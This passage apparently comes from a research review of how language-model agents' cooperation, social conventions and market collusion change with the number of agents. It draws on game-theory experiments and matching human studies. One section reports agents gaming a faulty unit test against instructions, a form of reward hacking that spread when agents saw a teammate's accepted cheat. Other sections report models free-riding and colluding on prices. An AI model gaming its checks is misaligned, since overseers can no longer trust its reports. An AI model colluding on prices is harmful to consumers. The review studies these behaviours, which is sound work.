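GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large each played ten rounds in English and Vietnamese with multipliers of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9, which return 0.37, 0.67 and 0.97 on each unit contributed. The models contributed more when the multiplier was higher. Contribution rates started at roughly 40 to 60 per cent and fell over time, usually faster in Vietnamese. When the prompt told the agents to be selfish, they contributed at most about 2 per cent of the time.

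The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise four strategies, including tit-for-tat, from a model's moves. They used it only on the prisoner's dilemma, because the classifier treats each round as one of the four possible outcomes for a pair. A three-player round has six outcomes even if an agent only counts how many others contributed.

This study also included a prisoner's dilemma, but its results don't show what difference the third player made, because the two games also differ in their payoffs and in the labels for the moves. The moves in the prisoner's dilemma were "Option A" and "Option B", while players in the public goods game chose to contribute or keep their money.

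### Free-riding by reasoning models

Models that reason at length before answering don't necessarily cooperate more. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, with 20 tokens per agent per round and a multiplier of 1.6. Each round, the agents chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the group with sanctions could spend 1 token to give another member 1 token or take away 3.

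| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free-riders (contributed 5 or less) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The first two are traditional models and the others are reasoning models. The pattern isn't uniform, since o3-mini had no free-riders at its medium setting. The return on a contribution was 0.23 if all seven agents joined the same group and 0.8 if only two did.

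All of these models are old, and reasoning may no longer make the same difference. Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models defected consistently in the one-shot games without a mechanism, with or without reasoning. However, the researchers had told the models to maximise their own points, while the prompts in the seven-agent game gave no goal.

Information about individual players seems to help language models cooperate, as it helped people in the ring experiment. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports games with ten agents and a multiplier of 3. Agents initially contributed about 55 per cent of their wealth. When they saw only the group's average, contributions fell by an estimated 3 percentage points per round. Showing every agent's contribution roughly cancelled the decline, and so did replacing one of the ten agents with a program that always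 contributed everything. With two such programs, contributions rose over time.

The programs' influence didn't last. In a final one-shot game with strangers, agents that had played alongside the programs did not contribute significantly more than the other agents.

### A target that everyone has to help reach

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) studies a different collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends up below 120, they lose all their remaining units with probability p. Each player keeps 20 if everyone pays an equal share of the target, and 40(1 − p) on average if nobody pays. The group should therefore pay nothing when p is below 1/2 and exactly 120 when p is above 1/2.

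Four of the five models tested paid about 20 units each at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and paying could only lose them money. When told in a new prompt that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid almost nothing at zero risk but still paid about 20 units at 10 per cent risk. Cooperation between copies of a model can therefore be a default that barely depends on the incentives.

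An equal split also misses the target if even one agent contributes less than its share. Groups of six Gemini agents reached the target in all 60 games. When Alibaba's Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six, the groups succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed 2 per round for nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups of Claude agents did better with the same replacement because they tended to contribute slightly more than necessary.

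This problem gets worse as the group grows if every player's payment is essential. If each player independently has a 2 per cent chance of missing a payment, a pair reaches the target 96 per cent of the time, a group of six 89 per cent and a group of 64 only 27 per cent.

Huynh and colleagues also simulated players who copy higher-earning models, keeping groups at six players but varying the population size. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen. Within any one game, the player who contributes least keeps the most, even if the whole group suffers. When 30 agents played in randomly mixed groups, they also compared themselves with players in more successful groups, and selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. A population of seven or eight was enough to produce this switch, although it depended on selection being strong enough and on which models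 were available.

Larger populations increased cooperation at moderate and high risk, whereas larger groups reduced it in the simulations by Willis and colleagues, which kept the population at 512.

### From two players upward

None of these experiments tests the same model in the same social dilemma with two players and then with more. *Theory of Scene* (2026) comes closest. In one of its tasks, agents choose targets and lose a step if they collide. As the team grew from two agents to five, existing prompting methods did worse in the cooperative and mixed versions of the task, but showed no common trend in the competitive version, where a collision doesn't stop the remaining agents from taking targets. This is mainly a test of coordination, so it doesn't show how group size affects the temptation to free-ride.

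The same study also varied the number of agents in GovSim, a simulation of a shared resource, but started with five and went up to 100. The resource stayed the same size, so each agent's sustainable share shrank. The existing methods had almost completely collapsed by 50 agents. Two of them failed partly because of an arithmetic mistake. The agents worked out that half of the resource would grow back, which would be a safe amount for one agent alone to take, but didn't divide that amount by the number of agents. A new method that did divide it almost eliminated overuse at every group size. Overuse that looks like greed in a large group may therefore come from failing to account for the other agents.

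*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) measured how often models broke public promises in groups of three to ten. In the volunteer's dilemma, the rate stayed between 35 and 41 per cent, with no clear trend across group sizes. So larger groups don't make every kind of uncooperative behaviour more common.

Larger groups can also struggle when there is no conflict of interest. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), players adjusted their guesses to reach a common target but received feedback only on the group's result. Both people and language models did worse in larger groups, and the models' performance often fell more. Some people, but no language-model agents, kept the same guess for a whole game, which left fewer players who needed to coordinate. People did this more often in larger groups.

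## How conventions and habits spread among language-model agents

Unlike agents in a social dilemma, agents who only want to match each other have no reason to defect, and any convention works if everyone follows it. But the number of agents can determine which convention they settle on, even when they only interact in pairs.

### The naming game

Researchers use the *naming game* to study how conventions form. Two agents drawn at random from a population each choose a word from a short list. In the version for language models, each agent gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. An agent starts with an empty memory and remembers both words and the points from each of its last five encounters. It does best to choose the word its next partner is most likely to choose, so each word has an equilibrium in which everyone uses it.

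The agents are not told that they belong to a population. The prompt, which appears in a preprint by Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), describes a 100-round game between Player 1 and Player 2, and the model has to say what Player 1 should do next. However, its partner may be new each time.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested four language models by having populations of 24 copies of the same model choose letters from a list. When the list had ten letters, populations of three of the models settled on one letter within 360 encounters. When the list had only Q and M, agents with empty memories chose each about equally often, but populations settled on M more often than on Q.

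Their figures for Llama 3.1 show where this preference comes from. Suppose Ada and Ben are two copies of the model and play only each other. Half of the time they match at once, about equally often on Q and M, and they then almost always stay with that letter. If Ada chose Q and Ben chose M, each nearly always switches to the other's letter, so they fail again. Each now remembers the same two rounds with the letters swapped. Ben then goes back to M 85 per cent of the time, but Ada goes back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. These rates would be equal if the model treated the letters alike. As a result, both choose M in 47 per cent of these third encounters and both choose Q in only 7 per cent.

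The model is more likely to choose M, but only when its history is mixed. This bias often doesn't matter for a pair, because half of all pairs match before they have such a history. In a larger population, an agent that has just matched on Q may next meet one that has just matched on M, so mixed histories keep occurring and the bias has more chances to affect the outcome.

### From two agents to thousands

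*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) tested many more population sizes. The experiments used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, with eleven pairs of words that carry social stereotypes, such as "man" and "woman".

Querying a model for every move would have been too expensive for large populations, so the researchers simulated the agents instead. With two words and a memory of at most five encounters, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers gave the model each memory, recorded the probability that it chose each word, and had the simulated agents choose words with those probabilities. In three test cases, simulated populations behaved much like populations of live models.

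With 24 agents, the populations departed from their members' initial preferences in three ways:

- **Amplified preferences.** Llama agents with empty memories leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and populations settled on "Mexican" more often than this leaning implied.
- **Created preferences.** GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but populations settled on "African" more often.
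- **Reversed preferences.** Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations settled on "gay".

The standard mathematical naming game, in which simple agents have a fixed bias, only amplifies that bias. The direction of the effect also depends on the language model. All four models had nearly the same initial preferences between "her" and "his", but Phi-4 and QwQ populations settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

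Larger populations were more predictable for every model and word pair. For GPT-4o choosing between "White" and "African", the results were:

| Agents | Chance of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small population, a word that gets ahead by luck soon fills most agents' memories. In a large one, lucky matches on the two words roughly cancel out, and the outcome depends on how the model responds to mixed histories.

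The population size at which the outcome becomes certain varies widely. It is two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White". Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appears only in populations of six or more, so a test with two agents would predict the wrong word for those populations. Larger populations may also fail to agree. Small Llama populations settled on either "old" or "young", but large ones kept using both.

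Every encounter in these simulations is between two agents, and the stored probabilities are the same at every population size. The outcome for two agents still doesn't predict the outcome for many, because most of the memories that matter in a large population rarely arise when two agents play only each other. The model's responses to all 1,365 memories would be enough to predict the result for any number of agents, but two-agent simulations reveal only a few of those responses.

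Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models in the earlier study may recognise the naming game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) replied that such contamination doesn't rule out genuine group dynamics that differ between models. The later results support this reply. Memorised results might explain why populations agree on a word, but they can't easily explain a reversal that starts at six agents, since the agents have no information about population size.

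### An equation for very large populations

To explain why large populations are so predictable, Flint and colleagues used the mean-field limit, the approximation for very large populations introduced earlier. Let x_k be the share of agents with memory k, and let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + sum over i and j of x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

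The first term counts the agents who had memory k until another encounter replaced it. The sum counts the agents whose memory is k after an encounter. It contains products of two shares because each encounter involves two agents.

The equation has no random element, and every population starts with empty memories, so an infinitely large population always follows the same path. In most cases this path ends with everyone remembering only one of the two words. Such a consensus is *stable* if a few agents with other memories would return to it instead of drawing more agents away. There are three main cases, here with examples from the stability calculations by Flint and colleagues:

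| Which consensus is stable | Example | Result in large populations |
|---|---|---|
| Only one | Llama, "American" or "Mexican" | Everyone settles on "Mexican" |
| Both | GPT-4o, "White" or "African" | Everyone settles on "African" if memories start empty |
| Neither | Llama, "less" or "more" | Both words stay in use |

When both words are stable, the outcome depends on the starting point. A large population of GPT-4o agents settles on "African" if the agents start with empty memories, but would keep using "White" if they had already used only that word. In a small population, chance can lead the agents to the other word, which is why three agents settle on "White" 40 per cent of the time.

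Committed agents, who always use the other word, can also overturn an established convention. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulates populations of 10,000 agents using the same stored probabilities. When all the GPT-4o agents could meet each other, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention was 10 per cent if the established word was the weaker of the pair and 17 per cent if it was the stronger.

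A change in a group's opinion can outlast the agents who caused it. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied agents who see everyone's current opinion instead of meeting in pairs. They temporarily added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a population of 50 Gemma 3 agents. On one question, the original 50 kept the added agents' opinion after those agents left, although they would have settled on the opposite opinion if they had started evenly split. On another question, even 225 added agents had no lasting effect.

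### Fixed neighbours and mixed populations

Flint and colleagues' populations are simple. All agents in a population are copies of one model, they choose between only two words, and any agent can meet any other. The models are also old now.

Passaro and colleagues tested the last of these assumptions by placing agents on networks where they meet only their neighbours. Of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always led to agreement, 40 favoured the same word on every network. The other two both involved GPT-4o. When 10,000 agents could all meet each other, they always settled on "she" over "he". When each had four fixed neighbours, they settled on "he" 95 per cent of the time. With 100,000 agents they always did, so the reversal isn't a chance effect of a small population.

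Fixed neighbours also helped Llama agents agree on "old" or "young". Large populations never agreed when any agent could meet any other, but they always did when each agent had four fixed neighbours, even with 100,000 agents. Agreement disappeared when Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the links before every encounter, so having only four neighbours at a time isn't enough, and the agents need to keep meeting the same partners.

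Mixed populations are less well understood. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) describes groups of 24 agents made up of large, medium and small models from the same family, such as Anthropic's Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Models of each size start with a memory full of their own label. In the example runs, one for each family, the whole group adopted the largest model's label. The earlier experiments with letters found that populations can also agree when there are 26 options, but nobody has mapped the effect of population size as thoroughly for more than two options as for two.

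### Cheating that spreads between agents

Some behaviour spreads in a large group much as it does in a small one. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with these results:

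| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Team of 4 or 16, only honest work in view | 4% |
| Team of 4 or 16, a teammate's accepted cheat in view | 94% |
| Network of 256, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| Network of 256, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

In a separate experiment, adding a single accepted cheat to the team's record raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent for Luna and from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1. Rejecting cheats helped only partly, since a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test. An AI code reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

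In the networks, each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest, leaving 191 free to choose. On the first problem, the share that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. The planted cheater's six neighbours were at most 3 per cent of the free agents, so the cheating probably started elsewhere too. Vaid found one possible cause in smaller tests, where seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0 to 14 per cent.

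The 44 and 94 per cent figures aren't directly comparable, because the networks didn't label any submission as accepted. The closest small-team test had one cheater among six teammates and no labels, and 61 of 80 agents (76 per cent) cheated. This suggests that a cheating neighbour had less influence in the networks, although warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating in some of them.

Vaid's results also show that a change in the instructions can easily be mistaken for an effect of teamwork. In the first round, before anyone could see a teammate's work, 33 per cent of team members cheated, compared with 7 per cent of agents working alone. But the team instructions contained an extra sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. When lone agents got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team members with an empty record cheated without it.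 Team size made no noticeable difference either. With an empty record, none of 155 agents cheated in teams of seven, and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256.

It makes sense that the effect of seeing a cheat carries over to larger groups better than the naming game results do. An agent in the network sees six others regardless of the network's size, and one working example can be enough for it to cheat. In the naming game, two words compete, and an agent's choice depends on a history of matches and failures that changes with population size.

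But cheating doesn't spread in every large group. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions in the networks was a cheat. The model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

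## What must be held fixed when comparing two agents with many

Many of the experiments in the last few sections changed the incentives along with the number of agents. This is hard to avoid, because "the same game with more players" can mean several different games. Adding players can make cooperation look easier or harder, depending on which game a researcher picks.

### Three ways to add players to a dilemma

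In the *gift game*, each cooperator pays 1 and gives 2 to every other player. The others receive 2(n − 1) in total, so each cooperator raises the group's total payoff by 2n − 3. The *pool game* is the public goods game with k = 2. Each contribution gains the group 1, whatever n is, and loses the contributor 1 − 2/n. In the *split-gift game*, a cooperator pays 1 and the other players share a gift of 2.

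| Game | Players | Cooperator's loss | Gain for each other player | Net gain for the group | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Gift | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.17 |
| Gift | 64 | 1 | 2 | 125 | 0.01 |
| Pool | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pool | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pool | 64 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Split gift | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Split gift | 4 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.50 |
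| Split gift | 64 | 1 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.50 |

The last column shows the lowest probability of another round at which permanent punishment can sustain full cooperation. As the number of players grows, this threshold falls in the gift game, rises in the pool game and stays the same in the split-gift game. With two players, the pool game isn't a dilemma, because a contributor gets the whole contribution back.

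Souly and colleagues used the gift game as their prisoner's dilemma, while Willis and colleagues used the pool game, so we can't treat their results as two measurements of the same group-size effect.

The split-gift game is the fairest comparison in most respects, but each player has less effect on each of the others as the group grows. No design can keep everything constant, because the group's net gain equals n − 1 times the gain for each other player, minus the cooperator's loss. At least one of these three quantities must change with n.

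### Other things that change with the number of agents

A contribution threshold can change the type of game. If at least half of the players must contribute, one contributor is enough in a pair, so each player hopes the other will contribute. If everyone must contribute, each player in a pair wants to contribute as long as the other does. Huynh and colleagues point out that the risk of collective failure can turn a defection trap into a coordination problem in this way. The chance of success also depends on whether the threshold grows with the group. If each player independently contributes half of the time, a group meets a threshold of two contributors 25 per cent of the time with two players, 69 per cent with four and almost always with 64. If the threshold is half the group, these figures become 75, 69 and 55 per cent.

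If an experiment shows players only totals, adding players also changes what they know, because they can identify a defector in a pair but usually not in a larger group. Showing every move avoids this, but each round then adds more moves to the history as the group grows. An agent that can remember only 40 moves can recall twenty rounds in a pair, ten in a group of four and less than one in a group of 64.

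When agents meet in pairs, each agent can get less experience as the population grows. With 10,000 encounters in total, two agents get 10,000 rounds of practice each, while 100 agents get only 200 each. A large population may then look worse at learning simply because each agent has had less practice.

As groups grow, an agent can meet more line-ups of co-players, but those line-ups resemble each other more. If training draws co-players from ten programs, an agent can face ten different partners in a pair and 220 different line-ups in a group of four. If each co-player independently cooperates half of the time, the share of co-players who cooperate has a standard deviation of 0.50 with one co-player, 0.29 with three and 0.06 with 63. An agent in a large group therefore gets little practice at responding to groups that are unusually cooperative or hostile. This could matter a lot, because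 the agents that Weis and colleagues trained learned to cooperate only when their partners varied.

Finally, welfare scores depend on the end points chosen for the scale. On a scale from 0 (nobody cooperates) to 100 (everybody does), a single defector lowers a pair's score by 50 points and the score of a group of 64 by less than 2. In the gift game, that defector reduces total payoff by 1 unit in the pair and by 125 in the large group.

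### Group size in experiments with people

Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, separated the number of people in a group from the marginal per capita return, k/n. They compared groups of 4 and 10 with returns of 0.3 and 0.75. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, added groups of 40 and 100. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013), in *Cooperation in Small Groups*, tested groups of two, three, four and eight, and also collected the averages from the earlier studies. People contributed these percentages of their money:

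| Group size | 1988, return 0.3 | 1988, return 0.75 | 1994, return 0.3 | 1994, return 0.75 | 2013, return 0.3 | 2013, return 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | – | – | – | – | 72 |
| 3 | – | – | – | – | – | 55 |
| 4 | 13 | 50 | 18 | 43 | 11 | 65 |
| 8 | – | – | – | – | 23 | 49 |
| 10 | 29 | 46 | 26 | 44 | – | – |
| 40 | – | – | 44 | 39 | – | – |
| 100 | – | – | 40 | 38 | – | – |

The 1988 results can support three different conclusions, depending on what we hold fixed. If we fix the multiplier (group size times return) at 3, contributions fall from 50 per cent in groups of four with a return of 0.75 to 29 per cent in groups of ten with a return of 0.3. If we fix the return instead, contributions rise from 13 to 29 per cent between the same group sizes at a return of 0.3, and hardly change at 0.75. Isaac and Walker concluded that larger groups contribute less when the return falls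 with group size, and that their results don't support an effect of group size alone. But Nosenzo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the rise at the lower return was statistically significant.

In the 1994 experiments, large groups contributed much more than small ones at the lower return. But most of these groups played for course credit over several weeks, and features of that design make the comparison less well controlled.

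- The software treated a missed deadline as a contribution of zero. In the later rounds at the lower return, missed deadlines made up as many as 60 per cent of decisions in groups of four, compared with 35 to 45 per cent in groups of 100.
- The experimenters rescaled each student's earnings between the lowest and highest amounts that student could possibly have earned, and paid up to 3 grade points. The highest possible amount grows with the group. At a return of 0.3, a student who contributed everything in every round instead of nothing gave up 1.3 grade points in a group of four, but only 0.07 in a group of 100.

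So the return was the same in laboratory money, but the temptation to free-ride was 19 times smaller in the rewards students actually received. This can't be the whole explanation, because three groups of 40 that played for cash in a single session contributed even more than the groups of 40 that played for credit.

Nosenzo and colleagues paid participants in cash and showed them everyone's individual contributions. At the higher return, contributions started at 71 to 77 per cent in all group sizes. They then stayed fairly stable in pairs until the last round, but declined in larger groups, fastest in groups of eight. This happened even though each unit contributed did more good in larger groups, producing a net gain of 0.5 for a pair and 5 for a group of eight. Groups of four contributed more than groups of three, against the trend, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

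No such comparison exists for pairs at the lower return of 0.3, because a group of two or three people loses money overall when its members contribute. The dilemma needs at least four people.

Nosenzo and colleagues also describe older experiments that used the same scaling as the split-gift game, with the private loss and the group's gain held constant. Cooperation was lower with three players than with two, and lower again in groups of six and nine. When the group's gain grew with the number of players, larger groups contributed more. A larger benefit to others seems to encourage people to contribute, but cooperation also seems harder to sustain in larger groups.

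Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, studied how these effects combine by connecting four German laboratories so that up to 100 people could play for cash at the same time. Groups of 100 with a return of 0.04 contributed 23 per cent on average, not significantly less than the 27 per cent in groups of eight with a return of 0.25. Doubling the return from 0.02 to 0.04 had a much larger effect than increasing the group from 60 to 100.

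They suggest that contributions depend on the return minus 1/n, which equals the group's net gain from a contribution divided by the number of players, n. This difference was 0.01 for groups of 20 with a return of 0.06 and for groups of 100 with a return of 0.02, and these groups contributed 12 and 13 per cent. The measure also fitted the data better than the alternatives in most of their regressions. However, those regressions included the experiments that had suggested the idea. The smallest groups had eight people, so the rule may not hold for pairs.

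These results may not carry over to language models. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes in a four-player public goods game that people had played before. The people's contributions declined over ten rounds, while the models' stayed flat or rose. Other models in the experiments described earlier contributed less over time, so the pattern depends on the model and the prompt. If a model's contributions don't decline in any group, an experiment with that model can't detect the faster decline that distinguished large human groups from pairs.

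### Markets with more sellers

Competing sellers face a social dilemma because they all earn more if they all keep prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the rest. In a *Cournot market*, sellers choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) found some collusion in markets with two human sellers. Markets with three tended to produce the Nash equilibrium output, and markets with four or five were never collusive.

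Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, tested whether the number of sellers itself raises output relative to the Nash level. In the usual design, average output was 1.02 times the Nash level with two sellers and 1.30 times with four, which matches the earlier finding. They also changed the payoffs so that each seller's profit depended on the average output of the others instead of the total, which kept the incentives the same for two, three and four sellers. The effect disappeared, with average output at 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00 times the Nash level, respectively.

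The position of the Nash output within the range of options may also explain the effect. In the usual design, sellers could choose any output from 0 to 50, and the Nash output was 26.7 with two sellers but only 16 with four. A seller choosing at random would average 25, which would look slightly collusive with two sellers and very competitive with four. The revised design changed the incentives but also used a narrower range with the Nash output in the middle. Hanaki and Masiliūnas therefore attribute the original effect to either incentives or the position of the options.

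The number of sellers still affected how much their choices varied. In the revised design, individual output was closer to the collusive level than to the Nash level in an average of 5.8 out of 20 rounds with two sellers, 4.1 with three and 3.0 with four. Very high output was also more common with two sellers, and the two effects cancelled out in the average, so a study that reported only average output would have missed the difference.

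### Pricing algorithms

Calvano and colleagues (2020) showed that two Q-learning programs can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that this result held when the number of sellers changed. In their own experiments, they ran markets with two to five copies of the language model DeepSeek-R1. This tests the effect of the number of agents more directly than the language-model experiments on social dilemmas described earlier. Prices rose 22 per cent above the one-shot Nash price with two sellers, 36 per cent with three, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five.

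These percentages are hard to compare because the Nash price and the monopoly price both depend on the number of sellers. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, gives both prices for a standard market with two and with four sellers, and the same demand formula gives them for three and five:

| Sellers | Nash price | Monopoly price | Largest profitable rise | Rise with DeepSeek-R1 | Share of largest rise |
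|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 31% | 22% | about 70% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% | 36% | about 80% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 54% | 11% | about 20% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 60% | 3% | about 5% |

The last column is only a rough guide, since it assumes that Keppo and colleagues' markets had the same demand as Lee's. By this measure, much of the extra price rise with three sellers may come from their having more room to raise prices, and the drop from three to four sellers is even steeper than it first appears.

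The gain from undercutting also grows with the number of sellers. When all sellers in Lee's market charge the monopoly price, one that undercuts can raise its profit by at most 22 per cent if it has one rival and 77 per cent if it has three. If undercutting leads to a permanent return to Nash prices, the probability of another round must be at least 0.39 to deter it with two sellers and 0.56 with four. So the decline in prices doesn't necessarily mean that language models are worse at coordinating in larger groups.

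Time is another possible explanation. Three sellers took longer than two to settle on high prices, and four took longer still. Five did not reach stable collusion before the experiment ended, but they might have in a longer one.

Lee's own experiments show how much the choice of model matters. All his markets had four sellers, and he measured collusion as

(average profit − Nash profit)/(monopoly profit − Nash profit).

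Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79 per cent of the extra profit, compared with 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 24 per cent for a DeepSeek model. Four copies of GPT-5 nano captured none because their prices drifted above the monopoly level, where too many customers stop buying. A price war could produce the same profit score, so Lee also reports prices.

Markets with one copy of each model were less collusive than the average market with four copies of one model. So an experiment that goes from two sellers to four by adding different models can't show whether a change in prices comes from the number of sellers or the mix of models.

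### Whether small games predict how teams perform

Many researchers study small games hoping to learn how agents will behave in real work. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested whether games can show this, using 41 open-weight models. Each model first played six games, normally with ten players in two groups of five. Copies of the model then worked in four teams of two or three agents, which analysed a dataset and wrote a scientific report with a shared budget.

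An AI judge scored the reports from 0 to 1. The table shows how each score changed with an increase of one standard deviation in five of the behaviours, after adjusting for the other games, model size and benchmark results:

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking more from a pool that all teams need | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.23 |
| More effort when the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
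| Contributing more to the group in a public goods game | −0.05 | +0.15 | −0.27 |
| Taking more from a common resource | −0.07 | +0.65 | +0.04 |
| Taking more from a common resource when others can punish | +0.02 | −0.52 | +0.31 |

The results are less clear than Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that behaviour in the games robustly predicts team performance. Only the first behaviour is associated with all three scores in the same direction. Models that contributed more in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports. The last two behaviours are very similar, yet their estimated effects on quality are large and opposite, which often happens when a regression can't separate two closely related measures.

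The 17,388 team runs also provide only 41 cases for comparing behaviours, because a model's behaviour in the games is the same in all its runs. The regression has no term for other differences between models, and its margins of error are probably too small. Kumar and colleagues present the results as associations, since some unmeasured ability could improve both game play and reports.

The study doesn't test whether two-player games predict anything, because none of its games had two players. Group size had no clear effect on how cooperatively models played in the games, but the study covered only a narrow range of sizes. One run of all six games took about 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for a single team run, so the games may be useful for choosing which models to test further.

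### What a sound test would contain

Suppose a researcher has found that two agents learn to cooperate and wants to know whether this holds for more. A good test would include the following:

1. **The original pair.** The same agents play with two players and then with three, four, eight and more. Going straight from two to 64 would hide where a change begins, and starting at four would leave out the original result.
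2. **At least two payoff scalings.** The split-gift game keeps the private loss and the group's gain constant, and the gift game keeps the loss and the gain for each other player constant. If cooperation falls in both, the scaling is unlikely to be the reason.
3. **Separate tests of information.** Every group size has a version in which players see each other's individual moves, and groups of three or more also have one in which they see only totals. The difference between the two shows how much depends on identifying defectors.
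4. **Equal experience.** Each agent gets the same number of rounds and learning updates, and training continues until behaviour stops changing. Agents also train with partners from the same pool at every group size and then play with partners they haven't met.
5. **A population of pairs.** If eight agents cooperate less in one game than two do, eight agents should also play in changing pairs. This separates the effect of having more agents from that of sharing one game.
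6. **A test of the mechanism.** If reciprocity is supposed to sustain cooperation, the researcher can replace one player with a recording of its moves from another game. If the others cooperate just as much with a recording that can't respond to them, reciprocity isn't the reason.
7. **Raw results for each group.** Cooperation rates, payoffs and the spread between groups are more informative than a single welfare score.

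The test also needs enough independent groups, because agents that play together influence each other. Nosenzo and colleagues give the example of an experiment with 210 people and 2,100 choices but only 13 independent groups. 240 agents make 120 independent pairs but only 30 groups of eight, so a test of larger groups needs many more agents for an equally precise result.
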